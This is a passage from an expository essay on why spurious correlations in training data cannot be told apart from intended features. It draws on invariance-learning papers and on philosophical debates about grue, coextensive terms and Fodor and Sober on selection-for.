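Suppose a few photographs show a cow in thick fog on visible grass. An annotator in world A has to make out the animal and mislabels 20% of these photographs, while an annotator in world B only has to see the grass and mislabels 2%. A label of 0 on a foggy cow is ten times as probable in world A as in world B, and a label of 1 is about 1.2 times as probable in world B as in world A ($0.98/0.80$). In world A, about two of every ten foggy cows would be labelled 0, and ten such photographs together would multiply the odds in favour of world A by about 20.

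All these cows are on grass, so none is a counterexample. The evidence comes from which photographs are mislabelled. The earlier result that random mistakes leave the odds unchanged relied on mistakes being equally common in both worlds for every photograph. Here the premise from outside the data is that people make more mistakes about things they cannot see well. A designer might reasonably rely on such a mild premise.

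Degrees also affect what a learner does, independently of the designer. The linear model has weights $w_1$ for the animal and $w_2$ for the background. If the grass is thin in some cow photographs, so that the background there is 0.5 instead of 1, the weights must satisfy both $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1$ to output exactly 1 for every cow. The only solution is $(1, 0)$, the animal rule. If the grass is always thick but some cows are half hidden, the only solution is $(0, 1)$, the background rule. In both cases, the signs of the two features agree on every photograph. The model uses whichever feature varies less within a class, and it would do so in both world A and world B.

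### The feature that fits better may not be the cause

With faithful labels, counterexamples show which feature the label follows more closely. Many people who call a feature spurious are asking something else: which feature causes the label, or which will go on predicting it in other places. The coloured digits of Lin and colleagues show how far apart the answers can be. In their pooled training data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. The full breakdown is:

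| | Shape matches label | Shape does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Colour matches label** | 0.6375 | 0.2125 |
| **Colour does not match** | 0.1125 | 0.0375 |

Shape and colour conflict in the cells with proportions 0.2125 and 0.1125, which together hold almost a third of the images. The label matches colour in about 65% of these counterexamples. Enough images would leave no doubt that the label follows colour more closely than shape.

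Lin and colleagues give two causal stories that both produce this table. In the first, a coin toss decides the shape, the label copies the shape with some errors, and someone then paints the digit to match the label, again with some errors. In the second, a coin toss decides the colour, the label copies the colour, and the shape is determined last.

Both stories produce the same table, as the top left cell illustrates. In each story, given the label, whether the shape matches it is independent of whether the colour does, so the two rates multiply. In the first story, shape matches 75% of the time throughout, while colour matches 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. The halves therefore contribute $0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$ and $0.75 \times 0.90 = 0.675$. In the second, shape matches 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, while colour matches 85% throughout,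 so the halves contribute $0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.68$ and $0.70 \times 0.85 = 0.595$. Both pairs average 0.6375, and the other three cells are also equal across the two stories.

The assumption behind the odds calculation also fails in the first story. The label matches the shape in 75% of all images, but in only 35% of those where shape and colour conflict. This is because the painter follows the label, so a digit whose label does not match its shape usually gets a colour that does not match its shape either. Someone who assumed a 25% error rate everywhere would give each counterexample a factor of 3. In 1,000 images from this story, they would find about 212 counterexamples favouring colour and 112 favouring shape, and would wrongly conclude, at odds of $3^{100}$ to 1, that colour was the intended feature.

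The test results show how much such a mistake hurts performance. A model restricted to the causal feature scored 72.1% on the test data when that feature was shape and 85.0% when it was colour. A model trained the standard way, which relies on colour in both cases, scored far below the first figure and close to the second. It did well in the second case because colour, the better predictor in training, happened to be the cause as well, not because the model had identified the cause.

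The general theorem of Lin and colleagues guarantees a second story of this kind, in which at least one spurious feature is a cause, whenever the spurious features are related to the label. This is plausible because a joint distribution fixes how often each combination occurs, but not the order in which its parts came about. One can draw the shape first, then the label, then the colour, or reverse the order, and choose the probabilities at each step so that each combination occurs equally often either way.

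Even given the theorem, one of the two explanations can be more believable than the other. Anyone who knows that the digits were coloured after their labels were fixed can rule out the second explanation. But that knowledge comes from knowing how the dataset was made, and they could not have learned it from any number of coloured digits.

### When the counterexamples cancel

The theorem in *Nuisances via Negativa*, by Puli and colleagues, rests on an even more symmetrical case, in which each of two numbers matches the label 90% of the time in training. Their mismatches are independent, so the numbers conflict in 18% of examples, and the label matches each number in half of those. In the odds formula, $s$ and $t$ are therefore equal on average, so the counterexamples cancel out.

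As a result, the four rules that tied under complete correlation still tie. The table shows their accuracy in the family of worlds where the first number is the reliable one.

| Rule | Training data | Second number always matches | Second number never matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first number | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Copy the second number | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 if both are 1 | 90% | 95% | 45% |
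| 1 if either is 1 | 90% | 95% | 45% |

In the other family the two numbers swap places, so the safe rule is to copy the second number. The problem is that the training data do not show which rule is safe. The task is not too noisy, because each family has a rule that is right 90% of the time in all its worlds.

The theorem is about the worst case, and it requires worlds in which the unreliable feature fails badly. If the second number matched the label at least 80% of the time in every world, a model that copied it would always be at least 80% accurate. In many applications the shift between training and use may be that mild. The training data do not show how large the shift will be, so a designer who counts on a mild one is relying on other knowledge about where the model will be used.

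### Records of where the data came from

In the first causal story about the coloured digits, only colour's relation to the label changes from one half of the data to the other, and in the second, only shape's does. Knowing which half each image came from would therefore be enough to tell the two stories apart, provided that the causal feature is the one whose relation to the label stays the same. Each half is an *environment*, a known source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a country or a year.

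Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, turn this comparison into an odds calculation. For a candidate set of features, let $p_e(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the label given those features in environment $e$, and let $g(y \mid x)$ be the same probability in the pooled data. The posterior probability of the candidate is proportional to its prior probability times

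$$\prod_{e}\prod_{i} \frac{g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei})}{p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei})},$$

where $i$ runs over the examples in each environment. If the candidate's relation to the label is the same everywhere, every factor is 1. If it varies, the pooled probability fits each environment less well than the local one, and the product shrinks as examples accumulate.

For the first story about the digits, shape scores 1. Colour has a pooled rate of 85% and local rates of 80% and 90%, so it loses about 1% per image. A hundred images therefore favour shape by less than 3 to 1, and 1,000 favour it by about 20,000 to 1. These figures hold only if the true rates are known, and with estimated rates the evidence would build up more slowly. Even with known rates, each image is much weaker evidence than a clean counterexample with a factor of 9 or 99. If colour's local rates were 75% and 95%, twice as far apart,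 each image would carry about four times as much evidence.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), has a similar result. In their linear model, the label depends on some features, the stable ones, in the same way in every environment, while the spurious features respond to the label with a strength that can vary between environments. They measure this variation, the *diversity* of the environments, by a number $\gamma$. Under certain regularity conditions, the sample size needed to find the stable features grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, so environments half as diverse require four times as much data. In a simulation with four stable features among 20, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features found from 20%, the share expected from picking four at random, to 100%.

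Zhou and colleagues prove that the stable features in this model cannot be identified at any sample size when diversity is zero. With the digits, for example, if colour matched the label 85% of the time in both halves and shape matched it 75% of the time in both, each half would have the same table as the pooled data, and knowing which half an example came from would add nothing. For the general case, Zhou and colleagues give a condition that guarantees identification, but it requires one more environment than there are independent spurious directions, which means two environments for a single spurious feature and 17 for 16 of them. Fewer can be enough when the spurious features vary in a simpler way, and the simulation with 16 spurious features had only four environments.

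Their tests on coloured digits are harder to interpret. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8 increased invariant risk minimisation's score on the worst-performing group of images from 61% to 84%. But the score for standard training, which ignores environment records, also rose, from 54% to 76%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from easier data rather than better use of the records.

Identifiable features can also be hard to find in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would recover the stable feature from a moderate amount of data. If a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm could do the same.

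### When the records are missing

Pooling data from different environments discards the information needed to compare them. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies networks of connected points, such as molecules, that consist of two pieces. One piece disagrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, and the other at a rate that varies. In the paper's example, the two pieces' error rates are (0.2, 0.1) in one environment and (0.2, 0.3) in the other. If we know which environment each example came from, we can see that the first piece is the stable one. When the environments are pooled in equal parts, the rates become (0.2, 0.2), and swapping the two pieces would not change the distribution.

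Some methods respond by creating artificial environments, starting from a guess about which piece is stable. They combine the supposedly stable piece with the other piece from a different example, and keep the first piece's label. Chen and colleagues work out what happens if the guess is wrong. If the pooled error rates are 0.25 for the truly stable piece and 0.15 for the spurious one, they become 0.5 and 0.15 in the new examples. The truly stable piece now predicts the label no better than chance, so the artificial data would confirm the wrong guess.

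Chen and colleagues propose two conditions under which learning without environment records should be possible. The spurious piece must vary between the hidden environments, and the two pieces must never be equally informative about the label in any of them, which is meant to exclude ties like (0.2, 0.2). They say the second condition also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. It is hard to see how it could do so alone, because colour matches the label more often than shape in both halves of both causal stories. Both stories therefore satisfy both conditions, and their pooled data are still identical. The method that Chen and colleagues build on these conditions also assumes an assistant model that is sensitive to changes of environment, and this extra assumption may be what resolves the counterexample.

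Lin and colleagues look for substitutes in side information such as a date, a location or an annotation. They prove that their method works only if the side information adds nothing about the label once the causal features are known. For every spurious feature, there must also be some way to group the examples by the side information so that the feature's relation to the label differs between groups.

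The first requirement rules out making the groups from the labels. If all the images labelled 1 go in one group and all those labelled 0 go in the other, the label no longer depends on shape within either group, so shape looks unstable even though it causes the label. Lin and colleagues show that the requirement also fails if the grouping can assign each labelled example freely, as environment inference does. The record of which environment each example belongs to therefore has to come from outside the labelled examples.

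Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. In one, a model learned to recognise smiles in portraits where smiling was correlated with gender, but it had no record of gender. Grouping the portraits by one other attribute gave 47.6% accuracy in the worst test condition, the same as standard training. Grouping by four attributes gave 63.5% and by seven gave 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with gender supplied. In another experiment, a model learned to classify land cover from satellite data on other continents and was tested on Africa. Grouping by location gave 66.1% and grouping by climate gave 62.5%. Their explanation is that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first requirement.

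### Stable features that are not the cause

Environment records show which relations to the label are stable. Identifying the cause from these relations requires further conditions, which recent work has stated more exactly. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, assumes that no environment changes how the label arises from its direct causes. The set of direct causes is then always *invariant*, meaning that the probability of the label given those features is the same in every environment. But many other sets can be invariant too, because adding any feature that the label does not influence, such as the day of the week, leaves the set invariant.

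Patel proves that the direct causes are the smallest invariant set if two conditions hold. Environments must differ enough that no set containing an effect of the label is invariant, and enough that no set omitting a direct cause is invariant. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

The coloured digits are an example. In the first causal story, the difference between 80% and 90% shows that colour is not invariant, so the first condition holds. But half the labels are 1 in both environments, so the empty set, which uses no features, is also invariant. The smallest invariant set is therefore the empty set, not shape. *Invariant causal prediction*, the standard procedure in this field, reports only the features that belong to every set that passes its test, so here it would report nothing, which is safe but not useful. The empty set also scores 1 under Wu and colleagues' formula, so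 they assume that only one invariant set exists. Invariant risk minimisation did find shape, because it rewards accuracy as well as stability. A third environment in which 70% of the digits had the shape that goes with label 1 would also have solved the problem, because about 60% of its labels would be 1 and the empty set would fail the test.

An effect of the label can also be perfectly stable. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) mentions downstream readouts in biological systems and variables that economists record after an outcome. In the paper's linear model, comparing environments is certain to reveal a single spurious predictor if the strength of its response to the label, relative to its noise, differs between them. But if hospitals perform a procedure only after a particular diagnosis, and every hospital performs it on the same share of diagnosed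 patients, a record of the procedure predicts the diagnosis reliably everywhere. Whether to call that record spurious depends on whether the designer wants a cause or a dependable predictor.

Invariance is also difficult to test in practice. Patel tried two natural designs for a statistical test, each meant to reject a truly invariant set 5% of the time. One rejected such sets 49.3% of the time, and the other always rejected them. His final design was better but still rejected them too often.

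Comparing environments also requires them to overlap. As Patel notes, the probability of the label is unconstrained where an environment has no data, which leaves nothing to compare. Under complete correlation, no environment contains cows on sand. Suppose the photographers visited ten countries and recorded the country of each picture, but found cows only on grass and camels only on sand. With accurate labels, animal and background would each predict the label perfectly in every country, so both would pass any test of stability. Recording the country could help only if some country had a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and with accurate labels that photograph would separate the animal rule from the background rule even without the record.

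## Philosophical arguments about properties that always occur together

Philosophers call two descriptions *coextensive* when they are true of exactly the same things, and *locally coextensive* when this holds within a limited group. "Shows a cow" and "shows grass" are locally coextensive in the 1,000 photographs. The argument from identical data shows that nobody can learn from such a file which description the labels follow. It does not settle whether there is a fact to learn, or whether the process that produced the file responded to it. Philosophers have argued about both questions, mostly using emeralds, frogs and hearts as examples.

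### Green and grue

The best-known example comes from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to be good evidence that the next one will be green too. Goodman invented a rival description, *grue*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are grue" means that the emeralds still unexamined on that date are blue, not that any emerald will change colour.

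Both hypotheses predict that every emerald examined before 2030 is green, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, as it was for the two designers. Examining another thousand emeralds this year would not change the ratio. A green emerald first examined in 2030 would refute the grue hypothesis, but someone could then redefine "grue" with the date 2040, and the new hypothesis would fit all the evidence.

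Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the language starts with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" should be rejected because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a partner, *bleen*, which swaps the two colours. For someone whose language starts with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions the date: a thing is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The same kind of reversal is why sparsity gave no basis for choosing between the animal and the background.

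Goodman answered that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one whose terms are better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used them more often to make predictions about things they had not yet examined. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue", which people have hardly ever used that way.

Goodman accepted that the observed emeralds are no better evidence for "green" than for "grue", and he chose between the two by how people had spoken in the past. He thought that entrenchment makes a category right, which implies that people who had always spoken of grue things would be equally entitled to expect blue emeralds. The article *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, first published in 1965, argues that his theory is no better a solution than the attempts he had rejected.

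For the cow and camel photographs, entrenchment would rule out artificial rules such as "1 if cow before 2030, and 1 if grass afterwards". But it gives no reason to prefer "cow" to "grass", because both words are old and widely used. Past labellers may well have meant the animal more often than the grass, but the prior odds already include that.

### Hearts and kidneys

"Green" and "grue" agree only on the emeralds examined so far. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) gives an example of two terms that may agree in every case. He says "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps true of exactly the same creatures, but differ in meaning. Insects may be an exception, because they have a heart of sorts but no kidneys like ours. A term's *extension* is the set of things it is true of, so Quine's two terms would have the same extension but different meanings.

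Quine considers the proposal that two expressions are synonymous if swapping one for the other never turns a true statement into a false one. He tests it on a simple language that contains terms for properties and relations, words such as "and" and "not", and ways to say "all" and "some". In this language, swapping "creature with a heart" for "creature with a kidney" never changes whether a statement is true, so the two terms would count as synonyms under the proposal. But they apply to the same creatures because of what Quine calls accidental matters of fact, whereas "bachelor" and "unmarried man" apply to the same people because of what the terms mean.

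The simple language has no words such as "necessarily" and no *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. A counterfactual can distinguish the terms, because an animal that lost its kidneys would still have a heart, at least for a while.

A labelled dataset is limited in the same way. It records which photographs show a cow, which show grass and which have the label 1, and replacing "cow" with "grass" in any true statement about those photographs leaves it true. World A and world B differ in the label the designer would have given a cow on sand, and the dataset has no such photograph.

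If hearts and kidneys occurred together in every creature, someone who sorted creatures by the wrong organ would never make a mistake. Quine remarks that, for most purposes, two terms that apply to exactly the same things are as close to synonymous as we need. But a classifier that confuses cows with grass can make mistakes, because the two are perfectly correlated only in the training data the designer collected.

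### What the frog detects

Frogs snap at flies, presumably because ancestors that caught flies left more offspring. Some philosophers have hoped to use such histories to explain what a mental state is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of this approach generally understand the function of a part of an organism as what it was selected for. If selection favoured a signal in the frog's brain because it led to catching flies, the signal would be about flies.

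The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought evolutionary history could not settle which of two properties an animal responds to if they always occur together. In *Against Darwinism* (2008), he imagines an environment where all the small black dots that pass a frog are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots then snap at the same moments, eat the same flies and leave equally many offspring, so the history of which frogs survived fits both descriptions. Fodor calls this the *disjunction problem* because the frog's signal might be about flies, or about anything that is either a fly or some other black dot.

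Snapping at flies and snapping at dots have different results only in surroundings where some dots are not flies. If most of the dots were pellets from an air gun, a frog that snapped at flies would do better than one that snapped at dots, which would fill up with pellets. The claim that selection favoured catching flies is therefore partly a claim about what would have happened in a pond full of pellets, where the frog's ancestors never lived.

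When a person does the selecting, their intentions determine which of two correlated traits they are selecting for. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind, and she may not even know about the roots. Natural selection has no intentions, so it cannot settle the question this way, and Fodor writes that "outcomes always underdetermine intentions".

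*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a mental state counts as the solution to a problem posed by selection only under particular descriptions. Foraging theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how animals look for food, could not make its generalisations otherwise. "Food" is presumably such a description and "black dot" is not. This is a good reason to say that frogs benefited from catching food, but it doesn't quite settle what the signal is about. A dark moving shape may set off the snap, while the nutrients in the fly keep the frog alive. Both are causes in the same chain, and a theory that explains the signal by its history still has to specify which one the signal is about. Dangling a pellet in front of a frog would show what sets off the snap, but not which of these causes determines what the signal is about.

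### Can evolution favour only one of two inseparable traits?

Fodor later directed the argument at evolutionary theory as a whole in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. They accept that species share ancestors and have changed over time, but deny that the theory of natural selection explains how.

In one example, some organisms in a population have hearts and the rest do not. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, so exactly the same organisms pump and thump. Some generations later, every organism has a heart. Most people would say that pumping helped the organisms survive and that thumping was a side effect.

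*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it survive and reproduce better, on average, than organisms without it. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Suppose that organisms with hearts, which both pump and thump, leave three offspring on average, and organisms without hearts leave one. Pumping and thumping are then associated with the same difference of two offspring, so there is selection of both traits. But if only pumping causes the difference, there is selection for pumping alone.

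Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the case against this distinction as four numbered premises. Applied to hearts, they are:

- (i) If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, certain counterfactuals must be true. For example, if the traits had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
- (ii) These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection-for.
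- (iii) Natural selection has no mind.
- (iv) There are no laws about selection-for.

It follows that there was no selection for pumping as opposed to thumping. The same reasoning would apply to any two traits that always occur together. Sober accepts (i) and (iii) and disputes the other two.

The case for (iv) is that whether a trait helps depends heavily on circumstances. Large size helps some animals in some places and harms others elsewhere. Sober answers that the gravitational force on the Earth also depends on many things, but there are still laws of gravity. He also gives an example of a law about selection, from the biologist R. A. Fisher. Suppose that a generation of 60 males and 40 females mates at random and produces 120 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males average two offspring and females average three. If sons and daughters take the same resources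 to raise, parents who produce only daughters will then tend to have more grandchildren than parents who produce only sons. Whenever males are in the majority under these conditions, there is selection for producing daughters.

Fisher's result is mathematical, and some philosophers reserve the word "law" for empirical discoveries. Sober thinks the choice of word does not matter. If mathematical results count as laws, (iv) is false. If they do not, (ii) is false, because we can use the result to work out what would happen in other populations even though it is not a law.

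In a reply to critics for the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2011) argue that the law of gravity needs to mention only masses and distances, whereas a law of selection would have to mention every kind of creature and every kind of environment. This is a fair reason to doubt that a single law could cover all of evolution. But (iv) is the stronger claim that there are no laws of selection at all, and Fisher's result applies to every species that meets its conditions. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also acknowledge that they have not proved (iv).

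### The sorting toy

Premise (ii) has a simpler weakness. Sober describes a children's toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, along with several disks whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When someone shakes the toy upside down and then right side up, the green balls fall to the bottom, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the red ones stay at the top. Size and colour match perfectly, but the toy sorts by size. It has no intentions, and we do not need a special law of toys to know that a small red ball would fall to the bottom.

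Fodor had already accepted this for a similar toy that lets round marbles through and stops square ones. Sober quotes him as agreeing that the toy sorts by shape and not by colour, and that how its mechanism works makes the relevant counterfactuals true. If a mechanism can make them true in a toy, (ii) omits an option, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not do the same.

The 2010 book makes two objections to the toy. The first is that the user's aims determine whether it selects for being big or for being small, since someone panning for gold keeps the large pieces and someone sieving flour keeps the fine ones. Sober agrees, but points out that the sorting depends on size in both cases and on colour in neither. The second objection is that we might equally well say that the toy sorts by colour. Sober notes that this contradicts the book's own statement, a page earlier, that what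 the toy does to the balls depends on their size but not on their colour.

### Whisky, ice and knocked-out genes

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini never denied that science can tell causes from correlations in general. In their own example, someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by trying whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. Sober uses this example against them. He argues that selection for a trait means that the trait causes reproductive success, so we can look for the cause in a population in the same way. We could muffle the heart's noise without stopping its pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, to see which affects reproductive success.

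With genes, biologists can really do this. Suppose that two genes always occur together in nature, so that every organism has both or neither. Sober suggests disabling one in the laboratory, then the other, then both. The average numbers of offspring might be:

| | Gene B works | Gene B disabled |
|---|---|---|
| **Gene A works** | 3 | 3 |
| **Gene A disabled** | 1 | 1 |

Organisms in the wild fill only the top left and bottom right cells. Those two numbers fit four hypotheses: only gene A matters, only gene B matters, an organism needs both, or either one is enough. The experiment fills the other two cells, and both are needed to decide among the hypotheses. The 3 in the top right rules out "gene B" and "both", but only the 1 in the bottom left rules out "either". Similarly, of the four rules that fit the photographs, a cow on sand rules out two, and a camel on grass is needed to rule out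 a third.

Manipulation therefore provides evidence by producing cases in which one property occurs without the other, not by extracting more information from the perfect correlation.

Separating the heart's pumping from its noise in an experiment takes some care. The noise comes largely from the valves closing as blood moves through the heart, so an experimenter who stopped the pumping would have to supply the noise artificially, and the substitute might have other effects. Experiments on living organisms also show which traits help now. A trait may have begun to spread for one reason and continued for another, so a conclusion about the past requires the further assumption that the trait helped in the same way then. Some pairs of properties cannot be separated at all, such as a triangle's having three sides and its having three angles.

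### What the authors say they meant

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reject Sober's reading of their 2010 book, on which there is no fact about which of two inseparable traits selection favoured. They reply that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness and that scientists can discover it, and they call the opposite view "preposterous". They object that natural selection, as Darwin's theory describes it, cannot pick out the cause. Scientists can run experiments, look inside a system or question whoever built it, but "all natural selection can do", they write, "is recognize correlations" between traits and fitness. If one of two inseparable traits correlates with fitness, the other correlates with it equally.

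The reply is not entirely consistent. In a passage about animal breeding, it says that without a breeder the distinction between the trait selected for and the traits that accompany it "can't be drawn". That sounds very like the view the reply rejects, although the passage may mean only that Darwin's theory cannot draw the distinction.

They also object to Sober's definition. The theory is supposed to explain why selection favours some traits by the fact that they cause reproductive success. If "selection for a trait" just means that the trait causes reproductive success, they argue, the explanation is empty, just as being a bachelor does not explain being an unmarried man. Sober had already agreed that selection for a trait and the trait's causing reproductive success are the same thing, with no mechanism between them, and he saw no defect in that. The objection fails because the theory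 also explains why a trait is common in later generations. The fact that hearts kept earlier organisms alive by pumping blood can explain why all their descendants have hearts, because these are different facts.

### The fact, the process and the observer

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that critics should separate three questions: whether there is a fact about which trait is the cause, whether natural selection responds to that fact, and whether anyone can discover it. By 2011 both sides agreed that there is such a fact but disagreed about whether natural selection responds to it. Sober has the better argument on that second question.

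Sober accepts that if two traits always occur together, one spreads exactly when the other does. But the toy also moves small balls and green balls to the bottom together, and it still responds to size. Repainting the balls would not change where they end up, but changing their sizes would. Similarly, if organisms survive because their hearts pump, silencing their hearts would not change which ones survive. The word "recognize" in the reply suggests that selection has to study the organisms and work out which trait matters, but size determines what passes through a sieve even though the sieve does not study anything.

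Sober's reply does not help an observer who has only a count of the organisms with and without hearts in each generation. Suppose that pumping is useful in one population, while in another the noise of the heart frightens off predators and the pumping does nothing useful. Hearts could spread at exactly the same rate in both, so the observer could not tell which trait was responsible in which population. The experiments would help, but only by adding organisms whose hearts pump without thumping or thump without pumping.

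In the photograph example, the designer corresponds to natural selection. The labels depend on either the animal or the ground, and there is a fact about which. The file of photographs and labels corresponds to the layers of balls in the toy, or to the count of hearts. A learning algorithm is in the observer's position because it receives only the results of the labelling, even though it is as mindless as natural selection.

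As with a sorting toy, there is a fact about which feature a trained model's answers depend on. Testing the model on inputs where the two features conflict can reveal that feature, but not which one the designer meant it to use.

Lee and colleagues propose asking the designer to label one cow on sand, which would be an experiment like those with whisky and genes. We could also ask the designer what the labels mean. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini note that people who bred animals for better wool or more milk also got animals with floppy ears and curly tails, and that we can find out which traits the breeders wanted by asking them. Labelling is similar because someone intended the result. But the answer would come from the designer rather than the training data, and a designer who had never thought about cows on sand might have to decide on the spot.

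## What the word "spurious" rests on: intent, cause or stability

Asking the designer what the labels mean makes sense if a spurious feature is one the designer did not want. But statisticians use the word for a correlation without a causal link, and many engineers use it for one that will not last. Ye and colleagues use all three ideas near the start of their survey. They describe spurious features as "non-essential", explain the name by saying that such features tend to change when the data shifts, and then give the statistical definition.

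*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, by Samuel Bell and Skyler Wang, surveys 287 papers and records the reason or reasons each gave for treating a correlation as spurious.

| Why the model should not use the feature | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
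| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not a cause | 12 | 4% |

Failure to generalise is a matter of stability. Relevance, harm and likeness to humans all depend on what somebody wants from the model, so they are closest to intent. Harm fits this category least well, because the people a model harms are often not the people who designed it. Bell and Wang mention filters for abusive comments. Some minority groups attract a lot of abuse, so a comment that names one is more likely to be abusive. That correlation is real and stable, but a filter that relies on it will also block innocent comments.

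### By intent

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Call that thing $Z$, and let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

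$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

apart from exceptions with probability zero. A feature is then spurious by intent if it predicts the label in training but the designer counts it as part of $Z$.

In world A, where the designer cares about animals, $Z$ is the ground. $X(\text{grass})$ and $X(\text{sand})$ might show the same cow in two places. The animal rule returns 1 for both pictures and passes, while the background rule returns 1 and 0 and fails. In world B, $Z$ is the animal, so the background rule passes and the animal rule fails. The two designers therefore give opposite verdicts on the same 1,000 photographs, and neither is mistaken, because the definition requires someone to choose $Z$. Veitch and colleagues accept this and say that each analyst must judge what is spurious for a particular problem. For example, it may or may not be reasonable to use a film's genre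 to predict how favourable a review is.

Nobody observes both versions of the same photograph, so Veitch and colleagues derive signs of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data if $Z$ is recorded. An invariant model's predictions should be independent of $Z$, either overall or among inputs with the same label, depending on how the data arose. Neither check distinguishes the two rules when the correlation is perfect. Every photograph labelled 1 shows grass and every photograph labelled 0 shows sand, so $Z$ does not vary within a label and every rule passes the within-label check. Every rule that fits the labels fails the overall check, because it predicts 1 on all the grass and 0 on all the sand.

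Intent can also depend on which labels are available. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a tench from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. ImageNet has a class for tench but none for anglers, so only the fish counts as relevant, though the angler would probably describe the picture differently.

### By cause

Arjovsky and colleagues describe causes with *structural equations*, which compute each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. For the label, the equation is

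$$Y \leftarrow h(\mathrm{Pa}(Y), N),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ is the set of direct causes, or "parents", of $Y$, and $N$ is the noise. A feature is spurious by cause if it predicts the label in training but does not belong to $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$.

In the cow and camel file, the label is a digit that somebody typed, so its direct causes are whatever that person responded to. If the designer hired an annotator, this may not be what the designer wanted:

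| Designer wants | Annotator looked at | Spurious by intent | Spurious by cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal | Ground | Ground |
| Animal | Ground | Ground | Animal |
| Ground | Ground | Animal | Animal |
| Ground | Animal | Animal | Ground |

The 1,000 labels are the same in all four rows. If a hurried annotator labels each image by the colour of the field, the animal is spurious by cause, even if the designer asked for the animal to be labelled.

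Some labels do not come from looking at the input. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast human annotations with the result of a tumour biopsy that accompanies an X-ray. Nothing in the X-ray causes the biopsy result, because both are effects of the disease. Similarly, if a farm's records supplied the label "cow", the animal would cause both the label and the shape in the photograph. The strict definition would then make every feature of the photograph spurious, including the cow's shape, which can't be the intended result. Eisenstein notes that when the label comes first, one can reverse the test and ask whether changing the label would change the feature. Replacing the cow in the field with a camel would change the shape in the photograph but not the ground, so only the ground would be spurious.

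Where an annotator did make the labels, we can test what caused them by pasting a cow onto sand and asking for a label. In the usual notation, this estimates

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{cow},\ do(\text{ground} = \text{sand})),$$

where $do$ means that someone set the ground instead of merely observing it. An annotator who looks at animals will answer 1, and one who looks at the ground will answer 0. But the pasted photograph and its label are then a counterexample, so the test works, like Sober's experiment on two genes, by filling an empty cell. It also has to involve the original annotator, or someone who labels in the same way, since another person might look at something else.

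### Features the label needs but does not follow

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show that the division used so far, between features that matter to the label and features that do not, is too coarse for text. A director's name in a film review may go with praise, but replacing the name does not change whether the review is favourable. The word "not" can affect the label. In one of their examples, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Removing "not" would remove the contradiction, but the word alone does not make two sentences contradictory. Researchers have called both features spurious, although a model should ignore the name and must use the "not".

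Joshi and colleagues measure the difference with two probabilities. For the feature "grass" and the label 1, they are:

- The *probability of necessity*: given a photograph with grass and the label 1, the probability that the label would change if the ground were something else.
- The *probability of sufficiency*: given a photograph without grass and without the label 1, the probability that the label would become 1 if the ground were grass.

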